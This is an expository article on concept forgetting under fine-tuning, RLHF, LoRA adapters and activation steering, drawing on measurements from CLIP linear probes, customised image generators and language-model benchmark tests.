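# Concept forgetting in fine-tuning, RLHF and adapters, and whether steering avoids it

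## What fine-tuning, RLHF, adapters and steering change in a model

Concept forgetting is a drop in an AI model's ability to recognise or use things it already knew, after someone adapts it to a new purpose. A "concept" here can be a traffic sign, a historical fact, a skill such as translation, or the habit of refusing harmful requests. Most organisations adapt an existing large model to their needs instead of building one from nothing, and hope to keep its other abilities.

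Developers have four main ways of adapting a trained model. Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adapters all train parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Steering leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and alters the intermediate results of its computation while it runs. Researchers who work on steering have often suggested that it avoids the forgetting that training causes. Whether it does depends partly on what each method changes and partly on what "forgetting" means.

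### Pretraining, weights and activations

A large language model is a neural network that developers first pretrain on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers stored in large matrices, until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Once training stops, the weights stay the same for every user and every question.

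Activations are the numbers that a model computes inside its layers for a particular input. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a chain. An embedding layer turns the input X into a first set of activations, A₁. Each later block computes A_ℓ = B_ℓ(A_{ℓ−1}), and a readout layer turns the last set into probabilities for the next token. The weights are inside the functions B_ℓ, so they stay the same when a new question changes the activations.

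Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer wants a model to answer customers' questions politely, briefly and in line with its returns policy. A pretrained model can describe an oven, read French and write Python, but it would do this job poorly because it was trained to predict the next token of a web page rather than to follow instructions. Given the words "my oven won't heat", it might well continue with a second complaint, as if from the same forum. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) starts from this mismatch between objectives. The training the retailer does to adapt the model is a form of "post-training", a term *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses for all training that follows large-scale pretraining.

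### The four methods

The retailer's most direct option is full fine-tuning. The retailer collects past questions with good answers and continues training the model on those pairs, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pretrained weights Φ₀ become Φ₀ + ΔΦ through repeated gradient steps that raise the log-probability of each desired answer, token by token. For a single weight matrix, **W becomes W + ΔW**. ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀, so training can change any weight, including those the model needs for French or Python. The objective contains no term for French or Python, so these abilities survive only if the training data happens not to disrupt them or the developer takes extra steps to protect them.

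RLHF also changes the weights, but it uses people's preferences as the training signal. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 training prompts. Contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team used a set of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model. The updated weights again have the form W + ΔW, but a different rule selects ΔW. During training, scores fell on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text.

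In practice, the retailer would probably start from a model that has already been through RLHF. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning after RLHF as the common order, and warn that even small later updates can compromise behaviour instilled earlier, such as safety. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations about ovens might therefore also damage the model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

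Adapters keep the original weights frozen and train a small set of additional parameters. Early designs inserted small new layers between the existing ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, instead adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. For an incoming activation h, the layer then computes **(W + BA)h** rather than Wh. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Hu and colleagues found that a rank r of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, where d reaches 12,288. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The low rank limits the form of the change but does not confine it to the topic of the training data, because the layer adds BAh to its output for every input.

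Steering changes the activation directly, replacing **h** with **h + αv**, where v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space, and α is the steering strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained such vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Adding a "Love" minus "Hate" vector made a model continue "I hate you because" with a compliment instead of an insult. The later layers process the shifted activation as usual. Turner and colleagues add the vector at one layer and at some token positions, while Beaglehole and colleagues add one at every layer and every position. For the retailer, v might stand for politeness or brevity. Such a vector seems poorly suited to conveying the length of a warranty, and the retailer would presumably still have to put facts like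 that in the prompt.

### How far apart the methods are

Changing weights and changing activations are more alike algebraically than they sound. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula based on what each adds to a layer's output. The last column below applies the paper's parameter counts to one square matrix of GPT-3's width, ignoring biases.

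| Method | Layer's output afterwards | What the method adds | Numbers to set for a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, RLHF | (W + ΔW)h | ΔWh | about 151 million |
| LoRA with rank 4 | (W + BA)h | BAh | 98,304 |
| Steering vector at the output | Wh + αv | αv | 12,288 |

ΔWh and BAh vary with the input h, whereas αv is the same for every input. A constant added to a layer's output is a bias, which most accounts count among a model's parameters, and Turner and colleagues therefore call their vectors "virtual bias terms". A developer could write αv permanently into the model and get the same outputs, which would make the steering a very small weight edit. However, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, a fixed vector's effect on the output varies with the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows.

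Steering can also use a shift δh that is a learned function of the activation h, rather than a fixed vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies shifts of this kind, trained in the same way as a fine-tuned model. It compares small changes to the activations entering a layer's feed-forward part with small changes to that part's weights. To first order, the two produce matching terms, except that changing the final matrix W_d adds a term (ΔW_d)m, where m is the activation reaching that matrix. Steering after the feed-forward part can supply this term, but steering before it cannot. The paper's method steers later still, after the block has added its input back to its output. It trained 0.04% of the parameters and, averaged across tasks and models, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

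A simplified block computes x + W₂F(x), its input plus a transformed copy. Fine-tuning W₂ can reweight the transformed copy but not x. A linear steering map applied after the sum changes both together and cannot, in general, separate them. Each method can therefore express functions that the other cannot.

Adila and colleagues define a theoretical "oracle", a shift δh = h_FT − h_base that gives the base model exactly the activations of the fine-tuned one. Applied to every input, this shift would reproduce everything the fine-tuned model does, including any loss of abilities. The oracle is used only in proofs, but it shows that a steered model can lose abilities even though its weights are unchanged. If steering causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, the reason must be which shifts people apply and how large they make them.

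### Concept forgetting and catastrophic forgetting

The older term is catastrophic forgetting, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, trace to work by McCloskey and Cohen, who showed that neural networks trained on one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones. The survey gives a general formula for a sequence of T tasks:

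F = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ [ L(θ_T, Xₜ) − L(θₜ, Xₜ) ]

Here Xₜ is the test set for task t, θₜ are the weights just after the model learned that task, and θ_T the weights at the end. If L is an error rate, a positive F means that the model has become worse, on average, at what it learned earlier. (The last task contributes nothing to the sum, hence the division by T − 1.)

The formula needs a test set for every earlier task. That was reasonable when a network learned to classify one labelled collection of photographs and then another, but a foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain broadly and reuse for many purposes, has no list of earlier tasks. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Nobody can list everything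 CLIP learned from them, and outsiders often cannot see a foundation model's pretraining data. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore coined "concept forgetting" for a fine-tuned model's reduced ability to recognise concepts outside the task it was tuned on, though they claim little conceptual novelty for the term. They measure it on datasets that the investigator chooses, by comparing how well a simple classifier can use the model's features before and after fine-tuning.

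Testing can reveal forgetting, but it can't rule out forgetting in abilities that weren't tested. If a retailer tests its adapted model on French and the score collapses, it has found a loss, but if French and arithmetic both hold up, it still doesn't know whether the model got worse at Python. A finding that steering or training "causes no forgetting" therefore applies only to the abilities tested.

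### Restoring the model and keeping its abilities

Discussions of steering often confuse whether the developer can get the original model back with whether the model keeps its other abilities while the adaptation is switched on. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls the first reversibility and the second specificity, meaning the degree to which an adaptation changes the intended behaviour without affecting unrelated behaviour.

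Restoring the original model is usually simple. A developer can undo steering by setting α to zero, and LoRA by unloading A and B, or by subtracting BA if it has been merged into W. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate component to remove, so the developer must load a saved copy of the old weights. Ostermann and colleagues say that researchers rarely measure reversibility because the answer is usually obvious.

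Restoration is of limited help to the retailer, because switching the adaptation off brings back the model's French but also stops it from acting as a shop assistant. The retailer could switch per request, with the adaptation on for customers and off for everyone else, but a customer who writes in French about a broken oven needs both abilities at once. That customer depends on what the model can do while the adaptation is active.

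Steering can do considerable harm while it is applied, even though it can be removed. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tested steered models for side effects on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. For most tasks the effect was negligible, but steering for sycophancy lowered the MMLU result by 0.21, and steering on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, lowered it by 0.13. The search for the best setting had chosen strengths as high as 32 and 8 respectively. With the strength held between 0 and 5, the average loss for the two tasks shrank to 9%, which is still not negligible. The paper calls these losses catastrophic forgetting, a slightly odd name because they disappear when the steering strength α is set to 0, but they still affect anyone using the steered model.

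The effects of adapters and weight updates depend on strength in a similar way. Xu and colleagues scaled local weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors by a multiplier m and measured what they call utility, the model's tendency to produce a coherent, on-topic answer whichever way the answer leans. Utility peaked near m = 0 and declined as m grew in either direction, with similar curves for all three methods. They measured utility on the same prompts they were steering on, so we can infer little about unrelated abilities such as French or Python. The result does suggest that damage from over-strong intervention isn't peculiar to one method.

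### The claim under test

The case for steering over training has three parts, and they can be true or false separately.

The first claim is that training erases concepts. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that naive fine-tuning and RLHF have known side effects on overall performance. Tests usually don't show that a concept has been erased, because a model may fail a test while still holding the relevant information in a form it no longer uses.

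Training also takes a lot of computing resources. Beaglehole and colleagues hope that work on steering will lead to alternatives to standard fine-tuning that need fewer. *Learning to Steer* (2025) supports this hope by pointing out that LoRA has to run a backward pass through the whole model to compute its gradients, which takes much more memory than the forward passes that simple steering needs. Whether steering has this advantage depends on which methods count as steering. *Learning to Steer* groups ReFT, which learns its interventions on activations by gradient descent, with LoRA as a method that needs more memory, while Ostermann and colleagues classify ReFT as steering.

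The third part of the claim, and the one it depends on most, is that steering avoids the loss. Turner and colleagues reported that their vectors preserved performance on tasks they did not target, but they deliberately left fine-tuning out of their comparisons. Ostermann and colleagues credit steering with preserving knowledge "insofar as" it can instil a behaviour without broadly affecting general capabilities, which is close to restating the question. They rate steering well on specificity and call the evidence for adapters mixed, but they describe all their ratings as indicative and based on earlier papers, not new experiments. They also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one may affect others. A vector too weak to change the target behaviour much will naturally leave other abilities intact, so a fair test would have the steered model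 and the trained model change that behaviour by the same amount, and only then compare what else each had lost.

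## Probe experiments that measure lost concepts in image models

Image classification is a convenient way to compare what a model loses under different adaptation methods, since anyone can check whether a photograph is labelled correctly. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP on ten image collections, one per copy, and tested each copy on collections it had not trained on. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on those collections fell in all ten cases.

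### Zero-shot accuracy and linear probes

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training made the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belonged together, and less similar when they did not.

As a result, CLIP can classify pictures without further training. To sort satellite images, a user writes phrases such as "an image of a forest" and "an image of a river", and CLIP picks the phrase whose encoding best matches the picture's features. In symbols, it picks the class i with the largest ψ(cᵢ)ᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the picture's features and ψ(cᵢ) is the encoding of class name i. Researchers call the share of pictures CLIP classifies correctly this way its zero-shot accuracy.

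A linear probe ignores the phrases. The investigator freezes the image encoder, computes features for a set of labelled pictures, and fits a simple linear classifier to them. If the classifier then does well on new pictures, the features must keep the classes far enough apart for flat boundaries to separate them. Mukhoti and colleagues define forgetting on a dataset D by the change in this accuracy:

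**ΔLP(D) = A_LP(fine-tuned encoder, D) − A_LP(original encoder, D)**

D must be a dataset not used in the fine-tuning. A negative value means concept forgetting, and a positive value means the encoder improved at a task it was never trained on.

Zero-shot accuracy is easier to compute, but it can mislead here because most of the methods in the study train only the image encoder. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every image's features, forests and rivers would be exactly as far apart as before, and a new probe would separate them just as well. Zero-shot accuracy could still collapse, because the image features would no longer line up with the unchanged text encodings.

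### The effect of training on satellite images

The ten collections cover cars, everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), textures (DTD), land seen from above (EuroSAT and RESISC45), German traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). Mukhoti and colleagues tried six existing end-to-end methods on each, which means training can change every weight in the image encoder.

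The simplest method puts a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, initializes it with the text encodings of the class names, and trains both with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A second method fits the classifier as a linear probe before training the rest. Two more methods use these same starting points but add a penalty called L2SP during training. The last two, FLYP and FLYP-CE, also train the text encoder, and FLYP keeps CLIP's original loss for matching images with text.

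EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten types of landscape. A linear probe on the original CLIP already scores 95.56% on it, and plain cross-entropy training raises this to 98.76%. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy on the eight other datasets, in percentage points. Its last column is for LP-init-LDIFS, a method that Mukhoti and colleagues designed to prevent this loss.

| Tested on | Plain training: zero-shot change | Plain training: ΔLP | LP-init-LDIFS: ΔLP |
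|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | −12.34 | −7.85 | +0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | −17.99 | −5.32 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | −24.64 | −9.78 | +1.06 |
| DTD (textures) | −7.13 | −5.85 | +2.66 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −6.39 | −8.39 | +1.98 |
| MNIST (digits) | −7.76 | −1.32 | +0.13 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | −28.44 | −2.16 | +0.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −14.24 | −5.12 | +3.03 |
| **Average** | **−14.87** | **−5.72** | **+1.32** |

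Plain training did more than twice as much damage when measured by zero-shot accuracy as when measured by the probe. The gap is widest for RESISC45, which, like the EuroSAT training data, consists of pictures taken from above. Training on EuroSAT presumably kept the features that distinguish such scenes but moved those features away from the phrases that describe the scenes.

The harm varied widely across other training tasks. Plain training on house numbers lowered accuracy on other datasets by an average of 11.12 points, the largest loss in the study, while FLYP training on cars lowered it by 0.01. Large losses were not limited to tasks that CLIP was bad at. Its probe accuracy started at 65.47% on house numbers but 98.65% on handwritten digits, and training on the digits still lowered accuracy elsewhere by 8.76 points. Perhaps pictures of single digits are so unlike most photographs that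 training on them makes the model forget a lot.

The averages also combine losses with gains. After plain training on traffic signs, ΔLP was −19.81 on CIFAR-100 but +16.81 on house numbers, possibly because many signs contain numerals. The reported average is −5.90; without house numbers, it would be about −9.1.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ImageNet, averaged ΔLP over five other datasets, and found that larger models forgot less. With plain training, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 2.92 points and the larger ViT-L/14 lost 2.33. The smaller version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without captions, lost 2.71 points and the larger version lost 1.92. The trend held in every model family tested at more than one size, but most of the differences are below one point and all come from a single fine-tuning task. These models are also small compared with current language models,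 so it would be risky to extrapolate to those.

### Keeping the weights close or the features close

Two of the remedies in the study work by adding a penalty to the training loss. L2SP, an older method, penalises the squared distance between the image encoder's current weights θₜ and its original weights θ₀:

**L = L_CE + λ‖θₜ − θ₀‖²**

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the new task, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. LDIFS, short for ℓ₂ distance in feature space, lets the weights move and penalises changes in the features that they produce:

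**L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φₜ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²**

Here xᵢ is one of N training pictures, and Φ joins the features from five points inside the network into one list of 192,000 numbers. Using only the last layer worked much worse, apparently because earlier layers also hold information that other tasks need. The penalty requires only pictures from the new task, so it can be used without access to CLIP's pretraining data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that it also kept features close to the originals on other datasets.

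The "LP-init" version of each method starts from a probe-fitted classifier. LP-init-LDIFS had a positive average ΔLP for eight of the ten training tasks, and LP-init-L2SP for seven. The weight penalty in L2SP therefore removed most of the forgetting too, but it made the new task harder to learn. On traffic signs, LP-init-L2SP reached 95.0%, against 97.81% for LP-init-LDIFS and 98.52% for plain training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods may be noise. The gap between −5.72 and +1.32 is much less likely to be noise, particularly as plain training did worse than LP-init-LDIFS on all ten tasks.

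Distance between features is a better guide to forgetting than distance between weights, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute nearly the same outputs, while a small change to an important weight can alter the outputs a lot. Whatever a model recognises has to show up in its features. The measurements fit this account. Models fine-tuned with LDIFS moved further from their original weights than those fine-tuned with L2SP, but their features stayed closer to the originals and they usually forgot less.

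*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) reports that retraining only the last block of CLIP's image encoder at a high learning rate (the size of each training step) changed the weights more than a gentler full fine-tuning did. Yet the first model kept 83.8% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the second kept 22.3%. Across 48 runs, a score for the similarity between old and new features ranked the models by retained accuracy with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the size of the weight change. Those runs cover only 16 distinct configurations, too few to rule out that the difference between the two correlations is due to chance.

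Plain feature distance may not be the best guide to forgetting either. In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP to preserve which pictures are neighbours in feature space, which left individual features freer to move. On EuroSAT, their models moved further from the original features than LDIFS models did, but forgot less. A distance that compares whole distributions of features ranked the methods correctly, while the picture-by-picture distance did not. Averaged over the ten training tasks, ΔLP was −4.37 for plain training, +0.86 for LP-init-LDIFS and +1.54 for Proxy-FDA. The figures for the older methods match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to the second decimal, which suggests that Huang and colleagues copied them and so extended the original measurement without replicating it.

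Rehearsal, a common defence against catastrophic forgetting, continues to train a model on data from earlier tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning CLIP on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 in sequence, using all the data so far at each step. The final model was within 0.1 points of its best earlier score on the first two tasks. But it lost an average of 4.74 points on six datasets outside the sequence, whereas LP-init-LDIFS gained 0.10 without any data from earlier tasks.

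### What a probe can miss

A probe is trained on new labelled examples before each test, thousands of them for most of these datasets. It therefore shows whether the features still contain the information in an accessible form, but little about whether the model would use it unaided. For someone who sorts aerial photographs with typed phrases, the loss after EuroSAT training is the full 28.44 points, even though a newly fitted classifier would lose only 2.16. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in ordinary classifiers, with drastic losses on known classes that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

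The reverse problem appears with methods that don't change the image encoder. CoOp, a form of prompt tuning, keeps CLIP's weights frozen and learns vectors that replace the hand-written part of a phrase such as "an image of a". Huang and colleagues report that after CoOp was tuned on half of each dataset's classes, accuracy on the other half was 10.99 points lower than with the original CLIP, averaged over 11 datasets. ΔLP would be zero here because the tuning doesn't change the image features. Like steering, CoOp can reduce a model's abilities without changing its weights.

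In the original study, Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting only for end-to-end fine-tuning of image encoders. They also tested two adapters designed for CLIP, but only for accuracy on the new task. The adapters did much worse on difficult tasks such as recognizing house numbers (about 69%, against 97.3% for end-to-end fine-tuning). The study did not cover RLHF, and it left language models to future work. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite it for the claim that fine-tuning methods, in which they include adapters, prompt tuning and linear probing, frequently cause concept forgetting. Linear probing cannot change the encoder. The claim may well hold for some adapters, but it needs separate evidence.

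### Low-rank adapters on image models

Xia compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four tasks, each with fewer than 2,000 training images, and measured how much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained.

| Training task | Full fine-tuning: task accuracy | Full fine-tuning: accuracy kept | LoRA: task accuracy | LoRA: accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 97.2% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
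| Pet breeds | 88.3% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| DTD | 71.8% | 21.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 94.6% | 7.0% | 80.8% | 67.2% |

LoRA may have kept more on traffic signs partly because it learned less. The results for pet breeds and textures are more informative, since both methods reached similar accuracy on the task and LoRA still preserved far more. The learning rate also had a large effect. Full fine-tuning on EuroSAT kept 55.0% of the CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest, so a comparison at one arbitrary setting could favor either method.

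Xia's figures, like any zero-shot scores, also need to be read with caution. The text encoder stayed frozen, so some of the apparent loss under full fine-tuning probably comes from features no longer matching the phrases, and a probe might find a smaller advantage for LoRA. The study is a single-author preprint on one family of models with short training runs, though LoRA's advantage appeared on all four tasks and on two further test sets.

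LoRA can also cause heavy forgetting. *Least but not Last* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 with several versions of LoRA and measured the drop in ImageNet accuracy. After training on textures, standard LoRA lost 28.65 points. A version that adapts intermediate principal components of the weight matrices lost 10.78 points and recognised textures about as accurately (86.00%, against 86.38%). The paper took its results from the fiftieth pass through the training data onwards, whereas Xia stopped after six passes. That could explain why LoRA appears to cause much less forgetting in Xia's experiments, although the models and tests also differ.

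### Customised image generators

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. Users often customise such a model with a few photographs, for instance of their dog, so that the model can draw that dog on a beach. *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2024) examines how such customisation affects everything else the model can draw. The paper's term "open-world forgetting" means much the same as concept forgetting.

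The researchers customised a model for ten subjects, including a cat, a bike and a lighthouse, using five photographs of each. They used two methods, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model so that a rare word stands for the new subject. Custom Diffusion changes only some of the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. As a safeguard, both methods already mix in general pictures of the same class during training, such as other cats when the subject is a cat.

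To test recognition, Laria and colleagues used the generator as a classifier. They added noise to a test picture, had the model predict that noise once for each candidate label, and took the label with the smallest error as the model's answer. After DreamBooth, average accuracy fell from 81.60% to 75.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.09% to 65.48% on pictures of food. Custom Diffusion trains only a small part of the network, but this gave little protection. Its accuracy was slightly higher than DreamBooth's on CIFAR-10 (79.98%) and slightly lower on food (65.25%).

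Accuracy on a single class sometimes fell much more than the average. It dropped by 64 points on one class of flower with DreamBooth, and customised models mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. These worst cases exaggerate the typical damage, because random error alone would make the largest drop among many classes look bad. They do show that the average is a poor guide to the damage to any particular concept.

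This test needs no retraining on labels, so it is closer than a probe to what a user would experience. It cannot distinguish a model that has lost the visual concept from one that has lost only the link between the concept and its name, though either failure gives the user the wrong picture.

The remedy that Laria and colleagues propose resembles LDIFS, except that it acts on the model's outputs. Write ε_θ for the noise that the model being trained predicts, and ε₀ for the prediction of the original model. On general pictures x′ with prompts c′ that do not mention the new subject, training adds the penalty

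**λ‖ε₀(x′, c′) − ε_θ(x′, c′)‖**

The existing safeguard uses similar pictures but trains the model to predict the noise actually added to them, whereas the new penalty trains it to match the original model's predictions, including its errors. With the new penalty added, DreamBooth models scored 80.98% on CIFAR-10 and 69.07% on food, and the measures of how well they had learned the new subject barely changed. The score for the worst-affected flower class still fell by 42 points.

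Classification also misses changes in how things look. A model customised on a lighthouse still drew a car when prompted for one, but the make of the car and the background had changed. Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images per prompt before and after customisation and compared the distributions of colours and visual features. The shifts were larger than those between two batches from the original model with different random seeds. An advertiser who needs a consistent style across a campaign would notice these changes.

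Laria and colleagues left out customisation methods that guide the generator while it runs, without updating its weights. Their experiments therefore show that training on a few photographs is enough to cause forgetting, but not whether a method closer to steering would have caused less.

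## Before-and-after tests of language models trained by full fine-tuning and adapters

Language models can answer benchmark questions directly, so researchers who study forgetting in them usually don't use a probe. They score the original model on general benchmarks, train it on something narrower, score it again on the same benchmarks, and count any drop as forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited comparison of this kind, found that LoRA preserved a model's general abilities better than full fine-tuning did. Later experiments found cases where LoRA caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, or more.

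These tests have to measure learning as well as forgetting. They also don't distinguish lost knowledge from other kinds of failure. A model that still knows the answer but no longer gives it in the expected form is marked wrong, much as CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell when its features drifted away from the phrases.

### Lost answers behind a small change in the average

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tracked individual questions instead of comparing averages. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on samples from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. For each benchmark, they trained the model on the questions it had got wrong, then retested it on the whole sample. A question counts as "learned" if the answer went from wrong to right, and "lost"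 if it went from right to wrong. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at a point where both had learned about the same number of questions. The net changes below are calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark (questions) | Right before training | Full fine-tuning: learned | Lost | Net | LoRA: learned | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (1,555) | 877 | 168 | 188 | −20 | 168 | 176 | −8 |
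| MedQA (1,272) | 568 | 191 | 264 | −73 | 193 | 286 | −93 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,270) | 946 | 104 | 88 | +16 | 104 | 79 | +25 |
| CommonsenseQA (1,096) | 824 | 86 | 163 | −77 | 86 | 164 | −78 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MMLU only slightly, from 56.4% to 55.1%, but the model lost 188 of the 877 answers it had previously got right, more than a fifth. Answers it had just been trained on made up for most of this loss. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.7% even though the model lost 88 right answers.

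The percentages for learning and loss have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. On MedQA, the fully fine-tuned model got right 27.1% of the 704 questions it had previously got wrong, and got wrong 46.5% of the 568 it had previously got right. It therefore answered 568 − 264 + 191 = 495 of the 1,272 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 38.9%, a drop of about 6 points rather than the 19 that subtracting the percentages would give. The LoRA model answered 475 questions correctly, or 37.3%.

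Across all four benchmarks in this experiment, LoRA lost 705 answers and full fine-tuning lost 703, so LoRA neither protected against forgetting nor made it worse overall. LoRA lost 22 more answers than full fine-tuning on MedQA, but that is weak evidence against it when the totals are nearly equal.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The MedQA questions used here have four options, so if the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about 235 of its 568 right answers would have been luck. But luck can't explain all the losses. Yang and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in four different formats. After full fine-tuning, the model still lost 207 such questions on MedQA and gained 47.

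"Learned" here mostly means memorised. When Yang and colleagues kept some of the wrongly answered MedQA questions out of the training data, full fine-tuning corrected only 9.7% of those held-out questions.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made far more difference than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The figures in the table come from plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which is more common and adapts the step size for each weight, the model fully fine-tuned on MedQA learned all 704 questions and lost only 181 answers. On the other three benchmarks, the model also learned far more with Adam, but it lost more answers than with gradient descent. The LoRA comparison used only stochastic gradient descent, and its result might well differ under Adam.

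### LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal learning

Yang and colleagues measured the medical answers that models lost through medical training. Biderman and colleagues measured what a model forgets outside the subject it is trained on. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used question-and-answer sets of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times. They searched for a good learning rate separately for each method.

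The tests of learning were HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The measure of forgetting was the average score on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge. The new-skill columns give each method's best score, which doesn't always come from the same point in training as the general average beside it.

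| Training | New skill: full fine-tuning | New skill: LoRA, rank 256 | General average: full fine-tuning | General average: LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instruction fine-tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, instruction fine-tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

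The code rows support the paper's title. Full fine-tuning on code instructions left Llama-2 only about eight points above random guessing, which would score about 33% on the three general tests. In maths, the two methods caused almost equal forgetting, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.8 points.

Biderman and colleagues point out that a model which changes less will trivially forget less, so they also plotted learning against forgetting for every length of training. In code, LoRA kept more general ability at a given HumanEval score. In maths, the curves for continued pretraining roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more. For instruction fine-tuning in maths, full fine-tuning had a slightly better balance. Raising LoRA's rank made the model learn more and forget more, so developers can use rank to choose a balance between the two. The researchers found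 it difficult to conclude that LoRA and full fine-tuning offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

At equal learning, the maths and Qwen results agree fairly well, but the code results differ. One possible reason is that code is further from ordinary English than word problems are, so full fine-tuning on code disturbs more of the model. The experiments also differ in almost every setting. Yang and colleagues used rank 16 and adapted only the attention layers (the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens), while Biderman and colleagues adapted every linear layer in each block at ranks up to 256. Xia's runs with CLIP showed that learning rate alone can produce a gap of this size. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across both designs, so the disagreement over code remains partly unexplained.

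*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2025) examined when LoRA loses its advantage over full fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider et al., 2025), LoRA often forgets less, but not always. Some training settings produce strong new directions in the weight matrices that don't line up with the pretrained ones, and these directions cause extra forgetting. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) similarly links forgetting to unchecked growth in the adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each direction.

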